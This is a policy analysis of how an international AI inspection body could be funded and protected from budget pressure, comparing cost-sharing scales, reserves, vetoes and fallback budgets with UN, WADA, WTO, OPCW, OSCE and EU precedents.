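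A ceiling would reduce that dependence, but it would also bring the amounts so close to the UN scale that measuring each country's computing power would hardly be worthwhile. If no country's share could exceed 22 per cent, the United States would owe $44 million under the computing formula. Other countries would have to make up the difference, which would raise China's share to the ceiling as well. The rest of the world would then owe $112 million.

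Basing shares on computing power would also tempt countries to hide it. National income is hard to fake on a large scale, and governments have many reasons to measure it properly. But inspectors would use the figures for computing power to decide where to go, so a country could understate them to avoid inspection as well as to reduce its bill. If China concealed a third of its computing power, its declared share of the original total would fall from 15 per cent to 10. Its bill would drop from $30 million to about $21 million, and the American bill would rise by nearly $8 million.

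Nine million dollars is trivial beside the cost of the data centres, and no government would run a secret programme just to save it. Fees based on declared computing power are more likely to make the declarations less reliable. A government that wanted to hide computing power for military reasons could present a low figure as an ordinary disagreement about fees. The United States would have a financial reason to exaggerate how much China was hiding. Inspectors need honest declarations much more than perfectly fair fees, so it would be better not to base the fees on what countries declare.

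Equal halves and the UN scale both avoid this problem. If members insist on some link to AI, they could group countries into a few broad classes by the number of frontier developers they host, since that number would be hard to conceal. The surcharge for the top class would have to be small, or the body would again depend too much on one payer.

### Fixed percentages and fixed amounts

A "fixed share" can mean either a percentage or a sum of money. The combined design fixes percentages. If the budget rises from $200 million to $300 million, a member with 22 per cent owes $66 million instead of $44 million. If the agreement fixed the American contribution at $44 million, the budget could not grow unless the other members paid for all of the growth. A treasury prefers a fixed amount because a fixed percentage commits it to paying part of an unknown total.

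The UPU's classes determine each member's percentage, and Article 145 of its General Regulations limits yearly spending to 39.5 million Swiss francs for 2026 to 2029. The organisation can adjust the limit for UN pay rises and Swiss inflation, but any further increase generally needs the approval of a majority of its members. The total it bills them has risen by less than 14 per cent since 1999. Such a tight limit evidently works for the UPU, but it probably wouldn't work for an AI inspection body if the computing cost of a test can triple in a year.

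### How often to reopen the scale

Frequent revisions keep the scale accurate, but they also give members more chances to argue over it. The UN adopts a new scale every three years. Its technical Committee on Contributions prepares the scale and has noted advantages in keeping the same base period for as long as possible. The committee meets for three to four weeks each year, according to the UN's *Committee on Contributions* page, and also reviews parts of the method at these meetings. The General Assembly has asked it to report on possible changes by the main part of the session that begins in September 2027.

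Updating the scale every three years seems about right for an inspection body too, if shares are based on national income. A rise like China's, from 15.254% to 20.004%, would add $9.5 million to a member's share of a $200 million budget. That would be unpleasant but manageable, and the body could phase it in over the three years. A scale that never changed would soon be badly out of date, and the members it favoured would resist correcting it. A scale based on computing power would go out of date much sooner and might need a new count every year.

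Recalculating the percentages automatically would be safer than putting them to a vote. The founding agreement could require each new UN scale, adjusted for membership, to take effect the following January without a decision by the body's members. The bargaining would then take place at the UN in New York, among diplomats who have many other issues to deal with. A government angry about an inspection report couldn't easily use the recalculation to demand a smaller share.

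The drawback is that the body would inherit whatever the UN decided. In 2000, under American pressure, the General Assembly lowered the ceiling on any one country's share from 25 to 22 per cent, and it could do so again. The agreement could protect the other members by fixing the body's own ceiling at 22 per cent. It should also make the formula much harder to change than the percentages, perhaps by reviewing it only every 12 years. If a review ends without agreement, the existing formula should stay in force.

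## What happens when a country does not pay its share?

When a powerful country stops paying an international organisation, the other members can seldom make it start again. An AI inspection body should therefore collect money far enough in advance to work for at least a year without its largest contributor. Penalties are also worth having, but they work better on governments that pay late than on those that have decided not to pay.

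The UN Charter obliges every member to pay the share that the General Assembly sets, but no court can seize a government's money to settle the bill. In many countries, the treasury can't pay until the legislature approves the money, and legislators may have promised voters to cut this kind of spending.

### The UN's cash crisis

The United States paid none of its UN dues in 2025. On 30 September, 57 members owed $1.87 billion, including $1.5 billion owed by the United States, according to the United Nations. The year ended with a record $1.568 billion unpaid, more than double the figure a year earlier. In January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned members that cash for the regular budget could run out by July, according to The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*.

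The United States owed almost all of the debt. Its share was nearly $2.2 billion in January, including its bill for 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. Venezuela came next with $38 million. (The $2.2 billion must include the 2026 bill, because all the members together owed only $1.568 billion when the year began. The Independent wrongly adds that bill, $767 million, on top.) Washington says it owes much less than the UN claims.

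The UN responded by cutting its 2026 budget to $270 million below the 2025 level, largely following a proposal to abolish almost 19 per cent of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* reports that the secretariat began the year with strict measures to save cash. It also moved more than 2,000 jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. The shortage left the UN struggling to fund human rights work in 87 countries, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”*.

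Cutting the budget does little to close the shortfall left by a member that does not pay, because it also reduces what the other members owe. If a budget falls from $100 million to $93 million while a member with a 22 per cent share refuses to pay, the others pay $72.5 million instead of $78 million, and the shortfall only shrinks from $22 million to $20.5 million. To close it, the organisation has to spend less than its approved budget.

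Until the middle of 2026, the UN's rules required it to return unspent funds to members, even if the funds had never arrived. If members approved a budget of $100 million but paid only $80 million, and the secretariat spent all of it, the UN still had to give back $20 million. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The change did not bring in any cash. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the next day that there was none "beyond August", and that he would stop other payments so that September's meeting of world leaders could go ahead (The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026)).

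The UN's finances improved in September, when China paid $641.4 million and the United States paid $725 million, leaving the United States owing $1.312 billion to the regular budget (UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*). By the end of the month, 141 members had paid in full and unpaid dues had fallen to $1.46 billion. But arrears for peacekeeping, which has a separate budget, had risen from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion in a year, as India's delegate pointed out (Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026)). Guterres has proposed a further cut of 1.2 per cent for 2027 but says savings alone won't end the crisis (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)).

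### Have the weapons inspectors lost money too?

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, but not the IAEA, the OPCW or the test-ban organisation. By October, however, Washington was reportedly limiting its funding for two leading agencies that verify controls on weapons of mass destruction. Stricker (2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department itself had described the agencies' work as directly advancing American security.

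It is unclear whether either agency has had to cancel inspections, and the effect would depend largely on which money the United States withheld. If the IAEA lost the voluntary contributions that help develop new instruments, the damage could go unnoticed for years, until the old instruments were out of date, but unpaid dues would immediately reduce the money for field visits. A government can apparently value inspectors and still limit their funding, so an AI inspection body couldn't rely on its usefulness to the United States to protect its budget.

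### The World Anti-Doping Agency

Sport has a longer record of a government withholding money from a watchdog over its findings. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for drug testing in sport and checks that countries and sports federations follow them. Governments supply half of its budget, and the Olympic movement matches what they pay. Each region owes a fixed share of the governments' half, such as 47.5 per cent for Europe and 29 per cent for the Americas, and its countries split that amount among themselves. For 2026, the United States owed about $4 million, roughly 7 per cent of WADA's spending, while Botswana and Benin owed $1,365 each.

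The dispute is mainly about 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a banned substance before the 2021 Tokyo Olympics. The Chinese authorities said the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food, and WADA did not suspend them. An independent investigation later cleared WADA's conduct, but American politicians of both parties were not satisfied, and some were still angry about how WADA had handled Russia's state doping programme.

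The Biden administration withheld $3,624,983 in US dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2024. The Trump administration withheld $3,842,482 in 2025 and $3,957,756 in 2026, bringing the total debt to $11,425,221, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). In February 2026, Congress barred payment by law until outside anti-doping experts and independent auditors had shown that WADA's governing bodies were doing their duty, as WTOP News' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026) reported. WADA rejected the audit demand, saying that it already had independent audits and that if every government attached conditions to its dues "it would lead to chaos" (Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*).

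At that point WADA called its finances strong, partly because other governments had given extra. By November its own risk committee considered finances its biggest risk (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The matching rule makes the problem worse, because WADA can lose an Olympic dollar for every government dollar it does not receive. If the Olympic movement matched none of the missing American money, WADA would lose almost $23 million in total. WADA ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024, and has since restricted travel, left posts vacant and reduced research funding. On 26 November 2026 its board nevertheless approved $56.3 million for 2027, an increase of 8.5 per cent, although the United States had still not paid.

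WADA has survived the loss of three years' dues from a major contributor, which is encouraging. But an AI inspection body funded on the UN scale would depend on the United States for 22 per cent of its money, about three times the share that WADA does. WADA, as a private foundation under Swiss law, also has a weaker claim to the money than a treaty organisation would. The Americans' main complaint was that WADA had been too soft on somebody else. A government might similarly stop paying AI inspectors for clearing a foreign rival's model, as well as for criticising one of its own.

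### What penalties cost a powerful state

The UN's main penalty is suspending a member's vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the Charter, this happens when a member is two years behind, unless the Assembly accepts that it was unable to pay. Venezuela has lost its vote, and Lebanon lost its vote in 2023. The United States was on course to lose its vote in January 2027, according to a former UN official quoted in The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026). After the September payments, a UN spokesman said the country was no longer at risk for 2027.

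So the threat of losing its vote may have worked, although an American official had said that any payment would depend on UN reforms. Avoiding the penalty cost only $725 million, slightly less than one year's dues, and a state that stays just under the limit never has to repay the older debt. The vote is also only one of 193, and a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto there even if it loses its vote in the Assembly. In September The Jerusalem Post's *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?* made this argument for withholding. The other members may also be unwilling to enforce the penalty. In 1964 the Soviet Union was two years behind because it refused to pay for certain peacekeeping missions, and the Assembly held almost no votes that session rather than take away the Soviet Union's.

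An AI inspection body could act sooner and take away something more valuable. WADA bars representatives of non-paying countries from its top panels, and the American member lost his seat on the executive committee when his government first refused to pay. About two years later the government still hasn't paid, so this penalty has limits too. In the combined design, a member in arrears could lose its budget veto after, say, six months. A large contributor would then have to let others set the size of its bill, which would probably bother it much more than losing an ordinary vote.

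Another penalty is to withhold services. The ITU pauses technical assistance to members that don't pay, and Curl suggests that an AI organisation could suspend access to scientific reports, meetings, computing resources or model evaluations. An inspection body would have to keep evaluating models, because otherwise a state could avoid inspection by not paying. It would be better to suspend access to the confidential parts of reports on other countries' developers. That would be a loss even to the United States, which can test American models itself but would struggle to get inspectors into a Chinese data centre on its own. The body should still send urgent warnings to everyone, including members that owe money.

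Charging interest would matter less. A year's interest at 5 per cent on an unpaid $44 million is $2.2 million, and a government that refuses to pay its dues won't pay the interest either. But interest could discourage late payment by governments that do intend to pay. Without it, they gain by paying late because they can use the money in the meantime. India paid its UN dues in February 2026 and China paid about seven months later. Interest at 5 per cent over those seven months would have added nearly $19 million to China's bill.

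Payment plans help countries that can't pay. Curl recounts that when Greece faced a debt crisis in 2011, CERN suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it. A powerful state loses nothing by ignoring an offer of a payment plan, and might accept one to recover its rights and then stop paying after the first instalment. The founding agreement should therefore restore a state's rights only as it pays.

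### How long a reserve would last

With a working capital fund, a state can't shut down the inspectors just by missing a payment, though the fund doesn't penalize the state for missing it. Suppose the inspection body with a $200 million budget keeps its spending unchanged and the other members pay evenly through the year. A member with a 22 per cent share owes $44 million, or about $3.7 million a month. If it stops paying, a reserve of $50 million, equal to three months' spending, covers the gap for nearly 14 months. If a member with a 50 per cent share stops paying, the gap is about $8.3 million a month and the same reserve lasts six months.

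The number of months a reserve can cover the shortfall is its size, measured in months of full spending, divided by the missing share of the budget. The table also includes a case in which members with shares of 22 and 20 per cent, roughly the American and Chinese shares at the UN, both stop paying.

| Reserve | 22% missing | 42% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month ($17 million) | 4.5 months | 2.4 months | 2 months |
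| 3 months ($50 million) | 13.6 months | 7.1 months | 6 months |
| 6 months ($100 million) | 27.3 months | 14.3 months | 12 months |
| 12 months ($200 million) | 54.5 months | 28.6 months | 24 months |

Late payers also use up the reserve. If the member with a 22 per cent share paid nothing and the one with a 20 per cent share paid on 1 September, a three-month reserve that was full on 1 January would run out in early August, a few weeks before the late payment arrived. The UN came close to this in 2026.

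Modest savings can make a reserve last much longer when the missing share is small. If the body spent 10 per cent less than its budget, the three-month reserve would last 25 months without the 22 per cent member's payments, instead of nearly 14. Without the 50 per cent member's payments, it would last only seven and a half months instead of six. This is another reason to cap each country's share.

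A reserve of six months' spending seems about right for a body that caps each member's share at 22 per cent. It would cover the shortfall for over two years if the largest payer left, and for over a year if the two largest did. The members could build it up by paying an extra 10 per cent for five years. But it would run out before the end of a hostile American president's four-year term. Covering the full term without cuts would take a reserve of about ten and a half months' spending.

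The drawback of a shared reserve is that the members who pay are lending to cover the one who doesn't, and they also have to refill the reserve. If they took over the missing 22 per cent permanently, their bills would rise by 28 per cent. Taking over 50 per cent would double their bills.

### Collecting the money early

Payment in advance puts more of the cost on the member that stops paying. Each country could deposit a year's dues when it joined, and the body would draw on that deposit first if the country fell behind. The deposit would cover the country's dues for 12 months, whatever its share. The same $200 million in a common reserve would last longer, as the table shows, but other members would be paying for part of it. The United States would deposit $44 million. It could still withdraw its funding after the 12 months, but it couldn't stop inspections immediately in response to a report.

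The difficulty is getting members to make the deposit, because legislatures dislike paying for work that hasn't happened and might worry that the body would spend the money on something else. A third party, such as a trustee bank, could hold the deposits and release a fixed part to the body every quarter. The contract would let the bank stop payments only for a narrow reason, such as the body's closure, and not because of a critical inspection report. If the body closed, members would get back whatever was left.

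A state that wanted its money back early would have to break the contract or put pressure on the bank, which would be more conspicuous than missing a payment. The choice of bank would therefore matter. Russia says it sent WADA about $1.27 million in December 2024, and that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the money because of sanctions. Whether or not this happened, an inspection body should keep its deposits where neither the United States nor China can easily block them, and probably in more than one country. Once it had spent the deposits, it would have to ask for money again.

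### Should legislatures be allowed to withhold?

Withholding can reasonably be defended as a way for elected legislators to hold unelected international officials to account. A legislature that must pay regardless has little influence over an organisation that wastes money or does its job badly. GZERO Media reports that the United States has repeatedly withheld money to push for reform at the UN, and that in April 2026 it demanded lower costs and changes to counter Chinese influence. Brett Schaefer, a former member of the UN committee that prepares the scale of assessments, told GZERO that it isn't unreasonable for large payers to want more control. The UN did make large cuts while the United States wasn't paying, though it may have had no alternative. WADA's critics can add that the audit had support from both American parties, not just one president.

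But an inspected state can use the same procedure to punish inspectors. A legislature could respond to a damaging report on a national champion by demanding an "independent audit" of the inspectors and withholding the money until it liked the result. To outsiders, this would look much like the American demand to WADA. The risk is plausible, since research described by GZERO Media found that China and Russia had blocked or cut funding for UN investigations into human rights abuses. Even if a legislature's complaint is sincere, the inspectors learn that some findings can cost them funding.

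The second danger is greater for an inspection body, because its reports are of little use if the largest payers can make it afraid to publish them. But members should have some other way to complain. The founding agreement could let a minority of members, perhaps a fifth, order an outside audit of the body's spending and methods, as long as all members kept paying during the audit. A legislature that was still dissatisfied could withdraw its country after giving a year's notice and paying that year's dues. It could then stop funding inspectors it no longer trusted, but it couldn't cut off their money as soon as they published an unwelcome report.

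## Who should have to approve a new budget, and should any member have a veto?

A two-thirds majority of members should be enough to approve an AI inspection body's budget, and any veto should cover only increases. A veto over the whole budget would make it easy for an inspected state to punish inspectors. The United States and China may still demand a veto before they join. Large members of other organisations have sometimes had one without any written rule, because the other members preferred not to outvote them.

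### How easily each rule lets members block a budget

Suppose that every UN member joins the body, pays by the UN scale and votes. The number of countries needed to stop a budget depends heavily on the voting rule:

| Rule for approving the budget | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|
| More than half of the members | 97 countries |
| Two-thirds of the members | 65 countries |
| More than half of the votes, weighted by contribution | 4 countries (the United States, China, Japan and Germany) |
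| Two-thirds of the votes, weighted by contribution | 2 countries (the United States and China) |
| 80 per cent of the votes, weighted by contribution | 1 country (the United States or China) |
| Consensus, or a written veto for every member | Any 1 country |

If every country has one vote, the members that pay little can outvote those that pay a lot. In 2005 the G-77 group of developing countries had 132 of the UN's 191 members, just over two-thirds. The United States, Japan, Europe and other wealthy countries paid about 85 per cent of the budget, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. members reach budget deal*.

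Weighted votes would solve this problem, but the two countries with most of the frontier developers would gain the most power over the inspectors. Poorer countries would have almost no say and might not bother to join.

### What the UN and the IAEA do in practice

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting to approve the budget. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, which would cut American contributions unless the UN weighted budget votes in proportion to each member's contributions. The General Assembly responded in December 1986 with resolution 41/213. The resolution did not change the Charter, but it asked the committee that reviews the UN's programme to decide by consensus, and the Assembly's budget committee to seek the broadest possible agreement.

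Since then the Assembly has usually adopted its budget without a vote, as it did for 2020, according to IISD. But no member has a legal right to prevent a vote. In December 2007 the Assembly passed a budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States voting against.

The IAEA's statute also requires a two-thirds majority, first in the 35-member Board of Governors and then in the General Conference of all members. The board agrees the amount and sends it to the conference, which can approve the budget or return it with recommendations. If the conference returns it, the board writes the next version. The board always includes the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so they strongly influence the budget without having a formal veto. In practice, the board normally settles the budget by consensus.

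### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two draft agreements in 2025 with very different budget rules. Both would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a body to verify the ban. The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The November draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

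| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the budget | A conference of all parties, with one vote each | An executive council, initially the United States and China, by consensus |
| Who pays | All parties | Members of the council |
| How shares are set | From the UN scale, with a floor and ceiling set by a 15-member council | By the council |
| Who approves a short-notice "challenge" inspection | A majority of the council | The council, by consensus |

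The September draft doesn't specify what majority the conference needs, and MIRI left the annexes unfinished. In the November draft, either government can block the budget, the division of costs and a challenge inspection. Other countries can join the agreement without paying, but they can vote on the budget only if they also join the council. Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by arguing that no agreement would work without both countries, and that an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent.

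Under Article III of the November draft, if the council can't reach consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted". The article names no fallback budget, so the old budget might continue, since a new one would be a change to it, or the body might have no budget at all. In the first year there would be no old budget to continue. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, the council still sets budgets by "unanimous consensus".

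The drafts also differ in how a budget crisis would affect developers. Under the September draft, a government has to report any training run above a certain size in its jurisdiction, and if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the deadline by giving notice, but without money it might have no staff to send the notice, so a government could help its developers by blocking the budget.

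The November draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before training can start. If a budget veto left no inspectors, no training could begin, so a government that blocked the budget to protect its developers might delay them instead. The veto would have less effect if the two governments paid these inspectors separately, as they might. An inspection body that could delay releases might likewise require its inspectors' approval before a release, although one government's veto would then hurt every country's developers.

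### The World Trade Organization's 2020 budget

In 2019, the United States used a budget objection to weaken the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it had long accused of exceeding its powers. It was already refusing to approve new judges. It was also the WTO's largest contributor, paying 11.6 per cent of the budget in 2018, according to Malay Mail (2019).

On 12 November 2019 the United States blocked the World Trade Organization's budget for 2020 and 2021. It cited alleged irregularities in spending on the appeals body and in trust funds paid for by individual members, Kanth (2019) reported in *US blocks revised WTO budget proposal for 2020-2021*. It also argued that the judges, who could make more than 300,000 Swiss francs a year, had an incentive to drag out cases, according to Bloomberg (2019).

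Two weeks later the United States offered to support a 2020 budget of 197.2 million francs if the WTO spent no more than 100,000 francs on the judges' fees and another 100,000 from the appeals body's operating fund. Bloomberg Law's *A U.S. Offer to Keep the WTO Alive Comes With Painful Conditions* (2019) put the cuts at 87 and 95 per cent. The United States also wanted to postpone the 2021 budget and limit how the WTO paid for arbitration, which members might use as a substitute for appeals.

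The United States got both spending limits and the postponement. The European Union, China, India and Turkey initially refused to support the deal, but the budget committee approved it on 5 December. Stewart (2019), in *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*, expected the WTO's General Council to confirm it the following week.

The limits reduced permitted spending by about 2.6 million francs, or 1.3 per cent of the budget. The full amounts stayed in the budget, but the secretariat couldn't spend them until the committee decided otherwise. Because the committee worked by consensus, the United States could also block any decision to lift the limits. In *US creates "new normal" on use of funds for AB members* (Kanth, 2019), one trade envoy said this amounted to a veto over reviving the appeals body.

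The budget deal did less damage than the refusal to approve judges. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December, which left too few to hear new appeals regardless of the budget.

Legally, the other members could have outvoted the United States. The WTO's founding agreement allows a two-thirds majority to adopt the budget if it includes more than half of all members. According to Stewart, 117 of the 164 members supported a proposal to start filling the empty seats, and 117 votes would also have been enough to pass a budget. But they would have had to break with consensus and risk a dispute over payment with their largest contributor.

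### The UN's six-month spending limit

The United States was less successful when it tried to use the UN budget for 2006 and 2007 to get management reforms, after a year of scandals that included one over the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq. Its ambassador, John Bolton, proposed a budget for only three or four months, so that members would have to agree on reforms before they approved more money. Nobody else supported this, according to The Washington Times (2005), but Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand suggested a compromise in which members would adopt a normal two-year budget of about $3.8 billion but at first let the UN spend only $950 million of it.

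Egypt and India led a counter-proposal for at least $1.35 billion, enough for nine months, according to DW's *UN Clinches Eleventh-Hour Budget Deal Linked to Reforms*. The G-77 reluctantly accepted the lower figure, and the Assembly adopted the budget on 23 December 2005. Bolton said he had obtained "a clear linkage" between reform and the budget (PBS News Hour, 2005).

The $950 million was a quarter of the two-year budget, so the UN could spend at its usual rate for six months. After that, it would have had to stop work unless the members agreed to release more. The G-77 thought the members had promised to lift the limit when the Secretary-General asked, but Bolton said there was no "automaticity", according to the United Nations' *Budget Committee Recommends Lifting of Spending Cap for 2006-2007 Biennium*.

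On 20 June 2006, the Secretary-General asked for the spending limit to be lifted. Eight days later, the budget committee recommended lifting it without a vote, though the United States, Japan and Australia dissociated themselves from the decision. The Assembly lifted the limit on 30 June. Bolton admitted that the "leverage was gone" and said the limit had not produced substantial reform, according to Human Rights Voices' *18-month U.N. budget approved*. The European Union disagreed, saying members had achieved a remarkable amount.

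The results probably differed partly because the United States wanted the WTO to stop doing something, but wanted the UN to adopt reforms that many members opposed. Other WTO members could satisfy it by cutting 1.3 per cent of the budget, and most of that cut fell on a tribunal that was about to stop working anyway. A government angry with AI inspectors would usually want them to stop doing something too, so the WTO is the more worrying precedent.

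### What major powers would gain from a veto

The best argument for a veto is that the United States and China may not join without one. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. A government that hosts frontier developers may also worry that other countries will vote for more and more inspections of its companies and make it pay much of the cost.

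Control over spending is a weaker argument for a veto because the sums are small. If the $80 million budget tripled, a member with a 22 per cent share would owe another $35 million a year, which the United States or China could easily afford. A veto would also give a legislature little control over spending, because diplomats would cast it. In June 2006 the American administration favoured paying its UN dues in full, but Bolton warned that Congress might not, as Leopold (2006) reported in *US Drops Insistence on UN Budget Cap for 2006*.

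A veto could also stop a majority from using the budget to expand the body's mandate. For example, members might approve money for "additional analysis" and later find that it had paid for a team to inspect military laboratories. Russia made a similar complaint about the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. According to TASS, it objected to paying for conventional work and a new investigation team through the same budget. But the members had created that team in an open vote, so it was not hidden in the budget. An AI inspection body could reduce the need for a budget veto by listing the permitted kinds of inspection in its founding agreement and making the list hard to change.

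### What an inspected state could do with a veto

The OPCW's dispute with Russia is also the clearest evidence against a veto. In 2015 Russia agreed to a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators found that the military of Syria, Russia's ally, had used them. In November 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block an extension of the investigation (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). The OPCW's members voted in June 2018 to create their own investigative team.

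Russia next refused to accept the OPCW's 2019 budget because it included money for that work. Members usually agreed budgets by consensus, but the treaty lets them decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, and they passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. They passed the next year's budget by 106 to 19, with Russia, China and Syria among those against, as Digital Journal reported. If Russia had also had a veto over the budget, it could have threatened to close the whole inspectorate unless the others dropped the team.

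Russia has continued to ask for something close to a veto. In November 2022 its ambassador said he voted against the 2023 budget partly because the team was "illegitimate", and he asked members to approve budgets "exclusively based on a consensus" (Shulgin, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, 2023).

If they had a veto, the United States or China could block the body's budget after a critical report on one of their developers. Even if neither used its veto, inspectors might soften their findings to protect the next budget. The danger grows with the number of countries that have a veto, as the five-year budget deadlock at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe suggests.

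Giving only the largest payers a veto would reduce that risk, but poorer members would resent it. According to the United Nations, the G-77 objected during the dispute over the UN spending limit that withholding money created "artificial political leverage" at the expense of the sovereign equality of states. An AI inspection body would need these countries to accept its findings, and would need some of them to let inspectors into their data centres.

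### Narrower vetoes

A member that vetoes a budget could have to publish its reasons in writing. This rule would have few drawbacks, but it probably wouldn't deter a determined government. Russia published its reasons at the OPCW, and at the WTO the United States could cite judges' pay even though it also objected to their rulings. The rule would be more useful if the member also had to name the highest total it would accept, because the others would then have a figure to negotiate over.

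A rule that required two countries to object in order to block a budget would have made the American threat at the WTO harder to carry out. But most powerful countries can find one ally, so the rule wouldn't have stopped Russia at the OPCW, where it had Iran's support, or the United States at the UN, where it had support from Japan and Australia.

Objectors could instead be allowed to block a budget only if they pay at least 25 per cent of it between them. But on the UN scale that would suit the United States much better than China. The United States would need a partner that paid at least 3 per cent, such as Britain or France, while China would need one that paid at least 5 per cent, and apart from the United States only Japan and Germany pay that much. China would therefore be unlikely to accept the rule.

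Members could veto the size of the total budget but would have no say over individual inspections. The head of the body would decide how to spend the money within broad categories, and outside auditors would check the accounts afterwards. MIRI's November draft would not fit this arrangement, because it requires both the United States and China to approve challenge inspections.

The founding agreement would also need to forbid conditions like the one the United States obtained at the WTO, which left the total budget unchanged but barred the secretariat from spending part of it. Members could still privately threaten to block the budget unless inspectors left a certain company alone. A single budget would also be safer than separate budgets for routine and controversial inspections, because separate budgets would let a member block the controversial inspections without being blamed for closing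 the body.

Letting members veto only budget increases seems the most promising option, because a hostile member could threaten much less of the budget. The WTO's budget was about 197.2 million francs in both 2018 and 2020, so the United States would have had no increase to block. The OPCW's budget for 2020 rose by 1.8 per cent, so even with a veto Russia could have stopped only about €1.3 million of €71 million.

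The cost of inspecting AI developers may rise quickly even when the work stays the same. If the computing cost of each test tripled and a member vetoed any increase, the $15 million for computing in the illustrative budget would pay for tests of 10 models instead of 30. The founding agreement should therefore adjust the existing budget for the measured cost of testing, up to a ceiling, and count only amounts above the adjusted budget as an increase. A member could then stop the body from hiring more inspectors or taking on new work, but couldn't force it to run fewer tests because computing had become more expensive, unless costs rose beyond the ceiling.

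## What should the body spend when no new budget is agreed?

When members can't agree on a new budget, an AI inspection body should keep spending what it spent the year before, plus the measured rise in the cost of the same inspections, up to a ceiling. Freezing the budget would keep the body open, but its work would shrink every year, as happened to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) between 2022 and 2026. If the fallback were zero, one hostile member could close the body by refusing every proposal.

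If a member can veto only increases, last year's budget is the natural fallback after a veto. The body would still need a written rule, because a budget can also fail to win a two-thirds majority and "last year's budget" can be ambiguous after a few years without agreement. It would also need a figure for its first year, when there is no earlier budget.

### Five possible fallbacks

Suppose that the invented body spends $80 million a year and that its members then fail to agree for five years. General inflation is 4 per cent a year, but the cost of doing the same inspections rises by 30 per cent. The amount the body could spend depends on the rule:

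| Fallback | First year without agreement | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The last approved amount | $80 million | $80 million |
| The last approved amount plus general inflation | $83 million | $97 million |
| The measured cost of the same work | $104 million | $297 million |
| A protected sum for inspections alone | $61 million | $61 million |

Much of the American federal government gets no new money when Congress fails to agree a budget, which is why many agencies closed for 43 days in October and November 2025. The threat of closure puts pressure on everyone to agree, but only if everyone wants the organisation to exist.

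Limiting spending to the last approved amount is simple and hard to dispute. The Sava Commission, which manages a river basin for four countries of the former Yugoslavia, does this. If its members haven't adopted a new budget, its secretary may collect contributions and spend up to the current year's amounts. An inspection body should also let its secretariat collect contributions, because permission to spend is of little use without the power to bill members.

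Raising the last agreed budget by general inflation would protect spending on salaries and rent, and statistical offices already publish the figures. But the increase would be too small if the cost of testing rose much faster than other prices. A formula tied to the workload would keep up, but someone would have to count the models and measure the cost of an agreed set of tests. Few treasuries would accept a formula that could nearly quadruple their bill in five years without another vote.

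The protected sum in the table covers technical staff, computing, visits and secure facilities, but not lawyers, accountants or offices. Inspectors couldn't work for long without those, so a member could severely weaken inspections while claiming to support them. A larger fallback budget would be better, with the head of the body required to pay for inspections before anything else.

The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from OSCE countries and has its own budget, planned a stricter rule in July 2026. If its members rejected a proposed budget, the budget would stay at its previous level, with no allowance for inflation, and the assembly would match its spending to the income it expected from members. This is prudent for an organisation that is using up its reserves. Russia's unpaid contributions had reached €1 million, a quarter of the assembly's yearly budget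 (Büser, 2026, *Report of OSCE PA Treasurer Johan Büser*). But under that rule, a member of an inspection body could cut the body's fallback spending just by announcing that it wouldn't pay.

### The European Union's monthly twelfths

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets one fallback for the EU's yearly budget and another for the long-term spending ceilings that limit it.

Under Article 315, if a year starts without a budget, the EU may spend each month up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount for each chapter of the budget, but no more than a twelfth of the amount in the new draft. For a chapter that had €120 million last year, the limit is €10 million a month if the draft raises it to €144 million, and €8 million a month if the draft cuts it to €96 million. The Council, where the national governments vote, can authorise more if the European Commission proposes it,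 and the European Parliament then has 30 days to reduce the extra amount. After the Parliament rejected the 1980 budget, the EU's predecessor ran on monthly twelfths until July of that year.

An inspection body could safely use the lower of the two figures only if its own secretariat wrote the draft budget. If a committee of members wrote it, the members could reduce what the body is allowed to spend by proposing a small budget and then refusing to pass it.

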